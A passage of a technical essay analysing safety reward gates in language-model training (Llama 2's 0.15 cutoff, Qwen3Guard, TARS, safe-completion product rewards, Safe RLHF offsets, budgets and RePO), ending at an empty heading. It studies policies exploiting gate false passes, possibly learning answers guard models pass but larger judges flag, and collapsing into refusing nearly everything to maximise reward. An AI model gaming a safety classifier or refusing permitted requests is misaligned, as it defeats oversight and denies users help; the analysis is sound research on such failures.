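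At the 0.15 cutoff, Touvron and colleagues report a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on Meta's safety test set, so the gate misses 45% of unsafe responses. If 200 of 1,000 responses are unsafe, the gate blocks about 110 of them and passes 90. If those 110 are 89% of everything it blocks, it also blocks about 14 safe responses. Roughly 10% of the 876 responses that pass are unsafe.

The safety model could detect many more unsafe responses at its nominal boundary of 0.5, the score at which its unbounded output changes sign. Touvron and colleagues report that it caught 90.4% of them there. An extra training loss term that taught it to separate safe from unsafe responses had raised this figure from 73.0%. Llama 2's cutoff of 0.15 is looser than the nominal boundary by 0.35 on the score and 1.73 on the logit. If the detection rates at 0.5 and 0.15 describe the same version of the model,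 using the lower cutoff lets another 71 of the 200 unsafe responses through.

In exchange, fewer safe responses fail the gate. The paper does not give the precision at 0.5, but it includes an example of a safe response that a cutoff of 0.5 would have blocked. In the prompt, the user asks the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invites her out for a slice after work. A cheerful, harmless reply received a safety score of only 0.44.

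The figure of 14 blocked safe responses is right only if precision stays at 0.89 when 20% of responses are unsafe. Precision depends on that percentage, which was higher in Meta's safety data. Both responses were unsafe in 35% of the pairs in that data and exactly one was unsafe in 18%, so 44% of all responses were unsafe. If the test set has the same composition, the reported precision and recall imply that the gate blocked about 5.3% of safe responses. At that rate it would block 43 of the 800 safe responses in the invented batch, and its precision would be 0.72.

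The test set also differs from the prompts to which the cutoff applies. Annotators wrote the safety prompts to elicit unsafe behaviour, so these prompts resemble the tagged ones, for which the cutoff is irrelevant. Unsafe responses are presumably much rarer on untagged prompts. If only 20 of 1,000 responses to untagged prompts were unsafe and the same error rates applied, the gate would block 11 unsafe responses and about 52 safe ones. It may block fewer safe responses than that, since a safe reply to an ordinary question is probably easier to recognize than a safe reply to an adversarial one. Checking this would require error rates on untagged prompts, which Touvron and colleagues do not report.

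The small KL weights would do little to keep the policy away from false passes. The batch with 200 unsafe responses has 90 false passes and 786 acceptable ones. At β = 0.01, false passes would become the majority under the best policy if each earned 0.022 more than each acceptable pass, or about a fiftieth of a standard deviation after whitening. A few hundred PPO iterations stop well short of the best policy, so this calculation does not predict what Llama 2-Chat learned. But it suggests that short training did more than the KL penalty to limit exploitation of the gate.

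### The step at the cutoff

On an untagged prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.14 receives a reward of −1.82 before whitening, whatever its helpfulness. At a safety score of 0.16, only helpfulness counts. A response with a helpfulness score of 0.8 then receives 1.39, which is 3.2 more than at a safety score of 0.14. A response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 receives −2.94, which is 1.1 less. The step disappears at a helpfulness score of 0.15, where both formulas give −1.73. Whitening changes the size of the step but not its direction.

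A safe response can therefore earn less than an unsafe one to the same prompt. Suppose the tagging misses a harmful request. A refusal with a safety score of 0.95 and a helpfulness score of 0.05 passes the gate and earns −2.94. A harmful answer with a safety score of 0.10 fails and earns −2.20. Training would favour the harmful answer even though the gate correctly blocked it.

Helpfulness scores this low do occur. Touvron and colleagues show a refusal to discuss pizza that scored 0.04, and two refusals to describe a dessert with a suggestive name that scored 0.07 and 0.09. A refusal to help a user cheat car buyers scored 0.20, which converts to −1.39, only slightly above the maximum for a blocked response.

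The height of the step is also partly arbitrary. Meta's ranking loss depends only on the difference between the outputs for two responses to the same prompt, so adding a positive constant to every output of the helpfulness model would leave the loss unchanged. But it would raise the reward of every passing response relative to every blocked one. The extra loss term fixes the safety model's zero point, much as the harm labels do in Safe RLHF, but nothing fixes the helpfulness model's zero point.

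The paper's appendix lists several responses with both scores, so we can calculate the reward each would get. The table gives these rewards before whitening, including what an untagged response would get with a cutoff of 0.5.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Untagged, cutoff 0.15 | Untagged, cutoff 0.5 | Tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to set up a Ponzi scheme | 0.21 | 0.98 | 3.89 | −1.32 | −1.32 |
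| Writes insulting jokes for a comedy roast | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.66 | −1.52 | −1.52 |
| Declines the insults but offers gentler jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 2.31 |
| Chats about pizza in character | 0.44 | 0.81 | 1.45 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Refuses to discuss pizza | 0.70 | 0.04 | −3.18 | −3.18 | 0.85 |

For the comedy roast, the insulting jokes earn a higher reward than the gentler ones at a cutoff of 0.15, but a lower one at 0.5. Another set of insults, similar in tone, had a safety score of 0.05 and would fail at either cutoff, earning −2.94. At a cutoff of 0.15, the rewards for the two sets of insults differ by 3.6 because their safety scores are on opposite sides of the cutoff.

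The tag matters more than the cutoff for the pizza prompt. The friendly reply beats the refusal at both cutoffs, although its lead shrinks from 4.6 to 2.9. The refusal would win if the prompt were tagged as risky. The reward for the Ponzi explanation, which Touvron and colleagues treat as unsafe, falls by 5.2 when the cutoff moves to 0.5 or the prompt is tagged. These hand-picked examples illustrate the rule but don't show how often each case arises.

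### Score distribution, calibration and ablations

The position of a cutoff matters little if few responses score near it. Touvron and colleagues found that adding a margin to the helpfulness model's ranking loss pushed its scores toward the two extremes, and that a larger margin strengthened this split. The safety model's scores seem less cleanly split, so the position of its cutoff matters more. Raising that cutoff from 0.15 to 0.5 increases the share of unsafe responses detected from 55% to 90%, which implies that about a third of unsafe responses scored between the two.

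Training also changed the distribution of safety scores. Touvron and colleagues compared two intermediate versions of Llama 2-Chat, one trained by reinforcement learning with adversarial prompts and one without. The version trained with adversarial prompts had higher safety scores on the test set and fewer scores near zero, so a cutoff of 0.15 would block fewer of its responses. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of the change was real, because Meta's safety model both provided the training signal and scored the responses.

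Touvron and colleagues checked the scores against human judgment by asking three annotators to rate each response on a seven-point scale. They plotted the average reward score at each rating and concluded that both reward models were well calibrated with human preferences. This supports using models trained on pairs to score responses one at a time. But it doesn't show that a safety score of 0.15 means a 15% chance of being safe, because the plot averages scores over responses with the same rating.

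The reported precision gives a rough check of the scores' calibration. If the scores were calibrated probabilities of safety, at most 15% of the responses below the cutoff would be safe, and 11% were. But the 11% is an average over all scores from 0 to 0.15, and the share of safe responses close to the cutoff could be considerably different.

The paper has ablations (experiments that remove or vary one component) for the ranking margin, the extra safety loss and the amount of safety data. The chapters on fine-tuning and safety and their appendices have none for the 0.15 cutoff. The closest evidence on over-caution comes from the experiment that varied the amount of safety data, not the cutoff. As that amount grew to about 100,000 examples, false refusals rose from 15% to 27% on 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet. On ordinary prompts, they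 never exceeded about 0.05%.

### Qwen3Guard's caps

Researchers would have to train several policies that differ only in the cutoff to isolate its effect, as Cundy and Gleave did with their lie detector. Three teams published related safety rewards in 2025, but none reports such a comparison.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model that labels text safe, controversial or unsafe, with strict and loose modes that differ in how they treat controversial text. The team used the guard's 4-billion-parameter version as a gating model to train Qwen3-4B, a language model that can answer directly or reason first. They compared two rewards. The guard-only reward is 1 if the guard labels both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise, including when it labels either one controversial.

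The hybrid reward adds a helpfulness score h from a separate reward model:

$$r=\begin{cases}\min(-10,\,h) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe}\\ \min(-5,\,h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal}\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An unsafe response can earn at most −10 and a refusal at most −5. The caps prevent the reversal possible under Llama 2's rule, because a safe response earns more than an unsafe one unless its own helpfulness score is −10 or lower. They also remove the slope below the cutoff, because every unsafe response with a helpfulness score above −10 earns exactly −10, whether it is slightly unsafe or very dangerous.

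The hybrid reward's treatment of controversial responses is unclear. The published formula uses "is_unsafe", but the explanation refers to "is_safe", which excludes controversial responses in the guard-only reward. The hybrid and guard-only rewards may therefore differ in where they set the gate as well as in how they score responses that pass it.

The training prompts all came from the harmful categories of WildJailbreak, a collection of direct and disguised harmful requests. The Qwen Team dropped any prompt for which eight sampled responses were all safe or all unsafe, since the policy would learn little from them. To avoid measuring success with the model that supplied the reward, they judged safety with Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, and WildGuard, another guard model. They also used WildGuard to count refusals. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. All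 figures in the table are percentages.

| | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals | Arena-Hard wins | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, before training | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Direct answers, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Direct answers, hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
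| With reasoning, before training | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| With reasoning, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| With reasoning, hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

Arena-Hard measures general answer quality, and the last three columns cover mathematics, programming and scientific knowledge. Under the guard-only reward, the policy learned to refuse almost everything, which was an easy way to earn the full reward because every training prompt was harmful and helpfulness earned nothing. Under the hybrid reward, safety rose sharply while refusals stayed at or below their original rate. Capabilities changed little overall, although the GPQA score with reasoning fell from 55.9% to 51.2%.

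The two safety judges disagree proportionally more about the hybrid policies than about the original model. Before training, Qwen3-235B classified 52.5% of direct answers as unsafe and WildGuard classified 35.3%, a ratio of about 1.5. After hybrid training, the rates were 13.5% and 1.9%, a ratio of about 7. The policy may have learned to write answers that guard models tend to pass but a larger model recognizes as unsafe, or the remaining failures may have been borderline cases on which the judges would have disagreed anyway. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* tests neither explanation. Under the guard-only reward, the judges agree almost perfectly, probably because refusals are easy to classify.

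### A tolerance for low moderation scores

In a recipe called TARS, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, used a cutoff that produces only a small step in the reward. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason about safety before answering. On harmful prompts, a moderation service scores the final answer from 0 to 1 in categories such as harassment and violence, with higher scores meaning more harm. If m is the highest of these scores, the safety reward is

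$$r_s=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m<0.1\\ 1-m & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An answer just below the cutoff earns 1, and an answer just above it earns about 0.9. An answer with m = 0.5 earns half the maximum. On harmless prompts, the reward comes from a general preference model, and the moderation score has no effect. TARS's cutoff therefore applies only to prompts labelled harmful, whereas Llama 2's applies only to prompts without a tag. In both schemes, mislabelling a prompt changes its reward formula, and in TARS a harmful prompt labelled harmless has no gate.

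Kim and colleagues say that they chose 0.1 to allow more freedom in exploration. The cutoff could do this because their training algorithm, GRPO, divides rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose that four of eight answers to a prompt have m = 0.02 and the other four have m = 0.06. Without the cutoff, their rewards would be 0.98 and 0.94, and the division would make GRPO push the policy toward the first four as strongly as if the difference were large. With the cutoff, all eight earn 1 and there is no push. The policy can then vary its safe answers without being trained on small differences in the moderation score, some of which are probably noise.

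Kim and colleagues tested TARS on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful behaviours, under four methods of attack. They varied the proportion of harmful prompts from 10% to 90% and measured how often each policy resisted attacks and how often it answered harmless but suspicious-looking questions. TARS had a better trade-off between the two than supervised training, preference training, or reinforcement learning without reasoning. One of the attacks, PAIR, uses a second language model to rewrite a harmful request until it succeeds. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, TARS resisted PAIR in 94% of the responses that finished their reasoning, compared with 73% for supervised training.

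Kim and colleagues compared different prompt mixtures, reward models and amounts of supervised training before reinforcement learning, but none of these comparisons varied the 0.1 cutoff. When they trained only on harmful prompts with the safety reward, the reward quickly reached its maximum, the responses became much shorter, and the policy refused even harmless requests. Qwen3Guard's guard-only reward had a similar outcome, although the two gates have different cutoffs and steps. In both cases the policy could earn the maximum reward by refusing, so moving the cutoff would probably not have prevented the collapse. Adding harmless prompts with a helpfulness reward prevented it.

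### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward without a cutoff, which OpenAI used in training GPT-5. One score, s, runs from 0 for a severe violation of the safety policy to 1 for full compliance, with intermediate values for borderline, minor violations. Another, h, measures helpfulness from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

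$$r=h\times s$$

When the reward is the product of helpfulness and the safety score s, a severe violation with s = 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. Other responses can make up for lower safety with greater helpfulness. For example, a fully helpful response with a minor violation and s = 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6, while a fully safe response that is half as helpful gets 0.5. The safe response would have to be more than 60% as helpful as the violation to get the higher reward. A gate would instead give the violation no reward with a cutoff of 0.7 and the full reward of 1 with a cutoff of 0.5.

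The definition of helpfulness makes this easier to achieve, because a response can score highly by completing the user's task or by serving the user's wider interests, for instance by clearly explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives. If such a refusal scores 0.7, it outscores the minor violation. Llama 2's rule rewards a refusal to an untagged prompt only for its helpfulness, and most of the refusals in Meta's examples scored low.

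For illustration, applying the product to Meta's scores gives the more sensible reply a higher reward for both prompts compared earlier. For the comedy roast, the gentler jokes score 0.44 and the insults 0.12. For the pizza invitation, the friendly reply scores 0.36 and the refusal 0.03. Llama 2's rule needs a tag or a stricter cutoff to rank the first pair correctly, and it ranks the second pair incorrectly if the prompt has a tag. The product still depends on the safety model's accuracy, since a severe violation with a safety score of 0.9 keeps 90% of its helpfulness reward. But a small scoring error changes the product only slightly, whereas the same error close to a cutoff can change which formula applies.

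Yuan and colleagues tested the approach on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. Their controlled experiment compared two models with the same architecture and amount of safety training, one taught when to refuse and the other trained with the new method. A reasoning model graded the responses. The new method improved safety on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, average helpfulness was more than one point higher with the new method, on a four-point scale.

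Human reviewers then compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. Among released models, GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than the older o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones, but these two models differed in many other ways.

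The unsafe responses that remained were also less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled experiment showed a similar shift toward milder failures, but slightly more unsafe responses to malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues attribute this increase to failures that are probably of low severity. A reward that penalizes minor violations only lightly could produce this pattern, but the controlled experiment cannot confirm that it did, because the new method also changed the supervised stage, where the model learned to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer within safety limits, and a refusal with alternatives. Isolating the effect of the product reward would require training another model with the same supervised stage and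 a gated reward.

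## Setting the cutoff stricter than the boundary

A cutoff stricter than the decision boundary withholds reward from outputs that the gating model narrowly classifies as acceptable. This blocks any harmful outputs that score between the boundary and the cutoff, but not those that score as clearly safe. Blocking those too would require a cutoff so strict that most safe outputs would also fail.

In the four-group example, tightening the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced the harmful share after training from 63% to 11% at β = 1, because every misjudged harmful answer scored 0.60. Suppose instead that half of those answers score 0.97, higher than even the plain safe answers. The same tightening then reduces the harmful share only to 48% at β = 1, and only from 97% to 95% at β = 0.5.

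The difference arises because false passes come to outnumber acceptable ones only if their extra reward exceeds β log(a/s), where a/s is the initial ratio of acceptable to false passes. A margin that removes 90% of the false passes and no acceptable ones raises this threshold by β log 10, or 2.3β. That is only 0.023 at the β of 0.01 that Meta used for its smaller Llama 2 models. If the margin also removes half of the acceptable passes, the increase falls to 1.6β. A margin therefore works best when it removes nearly all the false passes, which requires the gating model's errors to lie close to its boundary. Many of the lies that Cundy and Gleave's detector missed were close to its boundary.

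### An offset on the average cost

Safe RLHF applies its margin, d, to the average cost, which must be −d or lower. Dai and colleagues describe d in their conference slides as a hyper-parameter "to overshoot the constraint". They set it to 0 in the first of three training rounds and to 3 in the other two.

A response with a cost of −3 has a modelled harm probability of 4.7%, but a set of responses with an average cost of −3 can have a higher average harm probability. If nine responses have a cost of −4 and a tenth has a cost of 6, the average cost is −3 but the average harm probability is 11.6%.

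The offset also affects training differently from a stricter cutoff. For each response, Safe RLHF weighs the reward R against the cost C times a multiplier, λ. Adding the same constant to every response's cost would not change which responses do better, so d influences the policy only through λ, which Dai and colleagues update by the rule

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\big(\mathbb{E}[C]+d\big)$$

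where α is a learning rate. When the average cost is −2, the multiplier falls if d is 0 and rises if d is 3. The offset thus keeps raising the price of harm until the average reaches −3, and this price applies to every response. Moving a gate's cutoff from 0 to −3 would change the reward only for responses with costs between those two values.

Human evaluators judged 53.08% of responses to the evaluation prompts harmful before training and 2.45% after the third round. We can't tell how much the offset contributed to this drop, because the prompts, preference data and both learned models also changed between rounds. *Safe RLHF* includes ablations of the annotation scheme, the method of balancing the two objectives and the design of the cost model, but not of the offset d.

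### A label for disputed cases

A designer can also build the margin into the gating model's labels. Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", counts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode, so the designer can choose between two cutoffs.

To create the "controversial" label, the Qwen Team split its training data into halves and trained a strict and a loose classifier on each half by changing the proportion of safe to unsafe examples. (The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* is inconsistent about which proportion makes a classifier stricter.) Each pair of classifiers then labelled the other half, and any text on which the two disagreed became controversial. The label therefore marks text whose verdict changes when the boundary moves moderately in either direction. The team later used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct labelling errors.

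The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's F1 scores, in percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

| Test set | What the guard classifies | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Prompts | 90.8 | 76.3 |
| OpenAI moderation | Prompts | 68.3 | 80.7 |
| ToxicChat | Prompts | 69.5 | 82.8 |
| SafeRLHF | Responses | 69.8 | 64.5 |
| BeaverTails | Responses | 86.6 | 85.2 |
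| Think (reasoning and answers) | Responses | 84.0 | 80.2 |
| XSTest | Responses | 92.7 | 92.4 |

Strict mode is much better on Aegis and much worse on OpenAI's moderation set, because the people who labelled the two sets put the boundary in different places. An earlier two-label version of the model scored 86.1 on Aegis and 70.2 on OpenAI's set, both between the strict and loose scores. If a developer's policy resembles the one behind Aegis, strict mode is the right boundary for that developer and provides little or no margin.

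The modes differ less on responses, which are what a reward gate usually scores. The largest gap is 5.3 points on the English response sets, compared with 14.5 on the prompt sets. The Qwen Team suggests that some prompt datasets allow borderline requests on the assumption that the model will answer them safely, whereas others are meant to stop risky requests before the model responds.

Language can matter more than the choice of dataset. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, strict mode had an F1 of 91.6 in English and loose mode had 73.8. Across 30 less widely covered languages, strict mode averaged 79.8 and loose mode 40.7. Loose mode flags a subset of what strict mode flags, so its lower F1 must mean that it misses more harmful text. A loose cutoff that seems tolerable in English could let through far more harmful text in other languages.

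F1 is a poor basis for choosing a gate's cutoff. In the invented batch of 1,000 outputs, the strict cutoff has an F1 of 72% and the loose one 71%, although the loose one passes four times as many bad outputs. A designer who worries mainly about false passes might reasonably choose a strict cutoff even where its F1 is lower.

### A lower budget

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) tested several levels of strictness while keeping the rest of the training setup the same. The experiments trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that accepts images and text, on 120 harmful and 200 benign prompts. The gating model was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for yes-or-no questions. On harmful prompts, Jev estimated the probability that the response gave substantive help with the request. On benign prompts, it estimated the probability that the response refused and the probability that the response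 usefully addressed the request.

The basic reward was one minus the harm probability on harmful prompts, and a mixture of usefulness and non-refusal on benign ones. Han added a budget for the average harm probability and enforced it with an adjustable multiplier, as in Safe RLHF. A second budget of 0.10 limited refusals of benign prompts. A separate language model judged the trained policies' responses to 1,037 held-out adversarial prompts and 100 benign ones.

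| Harm budget | Scorer's harm estimate, end of training | Multiplier, end of training | Held-out harm | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0 | 12.2% | 4% |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 | 12.0% | 2% |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.42 | 7.6% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 3.78 | 6.5% | 3% |

The loosest budget had no lasting effect. Its multiplier peaked at 0.98 and was back at zero from step 53 of 80, after which the run was no different from one without a budget. The run with the tightest budget, 0.05, still hadn't met it when training ended. Its harm estimate was 0.09 and its multiplier was still rising, so its 6.5% reflects only 80 steps of pressure and may not be the level that budget would eventually produce. The multiplier did settle in a run of 120 steps.

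A second judge, which could see the images, gave higher rates of harm but in the same order, with 19.7%, 15.0% and 13.7% from the loosest budget to the tightest. The sweep used only one random seed, though, and when Han repeated the 0.10 budget with three seeds, held-out harm ranged from 5.1% to 9.8%. That range is much wider than the 1.1-point gap between the two tightest budgets, so the evidence that tightening the budget from 0.10 to 0.05 helps is weak. The evidence that a budget of 0.10 lowers harm is stronger, since the three-seed average fell from 11.0% to 7.5%, although one seed showed almost no improvement.

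A tighter budget can also fail because of the training algorithm. On a harmful prompt, the reward including the penalty is 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is the harm probability and λ is the multiplier. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the factor (1 + λ), so raising λ does not change the gradient. When Han observed this with another scorer, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but held-out harm averaged 10.2%, compared with 8.9% without a budget. He left out the division in the budget sweep to avoid this problem. A gate's margin does not cancel, because moving the cutoff changes which outputs earn the reward, not only the size of the differences between rewards.

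### Why an average can hide harmful outputs

Safe RLHF's offset and Han's budgets both limit an average. Such limits let very safe responses make up for unsafe ones, a weakness that Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a safe answer has a cost of −10 and an unsafe one has a cost of 5, so the average is −2.5.

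An offset of 3 would reject this pair of answers, but the model could comply by lowering the first answer's cost to −11 and leaving the unsafe answer unchanged. More generally, if a fifth of responses have a cost of −15 and the rest have costs just above zero, the average is about −3. Safe RLHF's stricter limit would then be nearly satisfied even though 80% of responses are on the harmful side of the boundary.

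Han's budgets allow less compensation, because a probability cannot fall below zero. If the average harm probability is 0.10, at most 20% of responses can have a probability of 0.5 or more, even if every other response has a probability of zero. For a budget of 0.05, the limit is 10%. The harmful responses could still all concern the same topic.

Peng and colleagues tested whether safe responses can offset unsafe ones by training a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average did not make the model any safer. Their alternative, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so a safe response contributes zero, however safe it is, and cannot offset an unsafe one. RePO trains responses with a cost of zero or less only for helpfulness, and also penalizes those with a cost above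 zero. This resembles a piecewise reward with its cutoff at the nominal boundary. A designer could add a per-response margin by using max(C + m, 0), which would penalize any response with a cost above −m.

The average cost and first safety rate below come from the Safe RLHF cost model that was also used in training. The last column comes from GPT-4's judgments, mostly on other prompts.

| Starting model and method | Average cost | Responses with cost ≤ 0 | Safe according to GPT-4 |
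|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before training | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B has an average cost of −12.50, far below what an offset of 3 requires, yet 9.4% of its responses have a cost above zero. On this cost model, an offset would have to exceed 12.5 to require any further improvement, and the policy could meet it without changing those responses. With RePO, the average cost was only slightly lower, but 3.9% of responses were above zero.

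The comparison on Llama 3.2-3B is more controlled, because Peng and colleagues trained both versions from the same starting model. RePO was also slightly more helpful than the starting model, by 0.16 on the reward model's scale, while Safe RLHF was less helpful by 1.20. However, removing compensation does not correct errors in the cost model. GPT-4 judged more than a quarter of the RePO models' responses unsafe, and a harmful response that the cost model scores at −5 would receive no penalty from RePO either.

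### The price in helpfulness

A stricter limit on harm usually reduces helpfulness, and a multiplier, λ, measures how much helpfulness is lost per unit of harm avoided. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) derives this for a model whose weights stay fixed. The method scores each candidate answer as its reward minus λ times its cost, where cost measures harm. Raising λ never raises the average cost of the best policy for that λ. If the starting model's average cost exceeds the limit, the right λ is the value at which the best policy's average cost equals the limit.

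The derivation implies that lowering the limit by a small amount reduces the best achievable objective by about λ times that amount. At λ = 0.6, which Chittepu and colleagues found for one model, lowering the allowed average cost by 0.1 would reduce the objective (reward minus KL penalty) by about 0.06. The objective falls faster as the limit tightens, because a tighter limit requires a higher λ.

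The method was tested by drawing several answers from the fixed model and choosing the one with the best combined score. Multipliers below the calculated value led to costs above the limit. Higher multipliers met the limit but reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. For Llama 3.2-3B, raising the multiplier λ from 0.6 to 2.0 reduced helpfulness and only marginally improved harmlessness, as measured by separate reward and cost models.

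GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed with λ. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. A judge that mostly fails to distinguish the two qualities would not detect a trade-off between them. Another possible explanation is that the learned models exaggerate differences between answers that matter little to other raters.

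This experiment changes the strength of the penalty while the limit stays fixed. Dai and colleagues similarly replaced Safe RLHF's adjustable multiplier with fixed weights on the cost. Weights of 5 and above sacrificed helpfulness for harmlessness, and weights of 0.5 and below did the reverse. With a budget, the best multiplier depends on how strict the limit is. A gate's cutoff and the size of the loss for failing it are set separately, so finding the best penalty strength does not show where the cutoff should be.

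### Limits that no policy can meet

If the cost limit is strict enough, no policy can satisfy it. To see what happens as the limit approaches that point, suppose a reference model gives two answers equally often. One is safe, with a cost of −4 and a helpfulness of 1, and the other is harmful, with a cost of 2 and a helpfulness of 3. With β = 1, the best policy under each limit is as follows.

| Limit on average cost | Harmful share | Average helpfulness | Multiplier |
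|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 2.76 | 0 |
| 0 | 67% | 2.33 | 0.22 |
| −3 | 17% | 1.33 | 0.60 |
| −3.9 | 1.7% | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| −3.99 | 0.17% | 1.00 | 1.40 |

A limit of zero still allows two thirds of the answers to be harmful, which is another case of safety compensation. Moving the limit to −3 cuts that share to a sixth. Close to −4, the multiplier rises quickly with very little improvement. No finite multiplier achieves −4, and no policy can go below it, because the reference model never produces anything safer.

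The formulas in Chittepu and colleagues show why the multiplier rises faster as the limit tightens. Each small tightening raises the multiplier by an amount proportional to β divided by the variance of the costs. As the policy concentrates on its safest answers, their costs become nearly identical, so the variance approaches zero and the multiplier grows without bound.

In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) explicitly require a feasibility condition for their guarantees, which is that some policy has an average cost strictly below the limit. They argue that a model that refuses harmful questions would be such a policy. They also assume a known upper bound on a ratio: how much better the best permitted policy does on the training objective than this safe policy, divided by the safe policy's distance below the limit. In constrained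 optimization, this ratio limits how large the multiplier needs to be.

A margin reduces the denominator of the bound on the multiplier. If the refusing model has an average cost of −5, it is 5 below a limit of zero, 2 below a limit of −3 and 0.5 below a limit of −4.5. The bound can therefore be up to ten times as large at a limit of −4.5 as at zero. At a limit of −5 the guarantee no longer applies, although a policy could still meet that limit exactly.

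An algorithm given an impossible limit keeps training without raising an error. In Safe RLHF, the multiplier λ keeps rising, and the training update gives helpfulness a weight of 1/(1 + λ), which is half the total weight at λ = 1 and a tenth at λ = 9. The weight would eventually approach zero, and the policy would learn only to reduce cost, most likely by refusing. Han caps the multiplier at 10, so when the limit can't be met, the cap determines the result instead of the budget. A multiplier that keeps rising after the cost has stopped falling is therefore a reason to check whether the limit is achievable.

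In their simpler implementation, Du and colleagues keep the multiplier from climbing by fixing it at 1, 2, 3 or 4. This is more stable and needs no human feedback during training, but it enforces no particular limit, and changing the limit would not affect the trained policy.

### False blocks and missing rewards

Too strict a cutoff fails differently, by blocking every answer so that the gate has no influence on the policy. In the two-answer example, suppose the reward is an answer's helpfulness if it passes the gate and zero if it is blocked. Any cutoff between the two answers' costs blocks only the harmful answer and reduces its share from 50% to 27%. A cutoff below −4 blocks both, so both get zero reward and the harmful share stays at 50%.

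A strict gate can fail nearly every output on some prompts. If the gate gives a fixed reward for passing, GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every output fails. With eight outputs per prompt, 83% of groups contain both passing and failing outputs if each output has a 20% chance of passing, 34% if the chance is 5%, and 8% if it is 1%. So tightening the cutoff can slow learning most on the prompts where the policy is furthest from an acceptable answer. Llama 2's rule avoids this problem because its reward still varies below the cutoff.

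Prompt selection can hide the problem. Like the Qwen Team, Han kept only harmful prompts that drew both harmful and harmless answers, which left 130 of 598 candidates. The judge's strictness affects which prompts pass this filter, so a designer who tightens the cutoff may need to select prompts again.

False blocks remove acceptable rivals to the false passes, as in the four-group example, and can also lead to over-refusal. Han's trained policies refused only 2% to 4% of benign prompts at every budget, which suggests that tightening did not cause over-refusal. But he tested only 100 benign prompts, and three refusals in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 8%. As he tightened the budget, refusals of harmful requests rose from 40.9% to 53.9%, and scores on a general test of image understanding did not fall.

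Han also protected benign prompts by labelling each training prompt as harmful or benign in advance and applying the harm penalty only to the harmful ones. A mistaken harm score therefore could not reduce the reward for a harmless answer to a benign prompt. The refusal budget and the reward for usefulness gave further protection. Llama 2's gate does not separate prompts this way, so a stricter cutoff would withhold the helpfulness reward from some good answers to ordinary questions.

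Han also tested a much cruder way of making a model stricter, which was to instruct the untrained model to decline harmful requests. This lowered held-out harm from 17.1% to 5.0%, a lower rate than any budget in the sweep achieved, but the model refused 25% of the benign prompts instead of 3%.

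## How large a margin to set

A designer can calculate a margin from how harmful false passes are relative to false blocks, from how difficult it is for a policy to raise its score, or from a statistical bound on the rate of false passes. A designer who can measure true quality during training can also set a limit at the score above which true quality stops improving. Each method relies on assumptions about the policy's outputs that training can make false.

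### The cost-ratio rule

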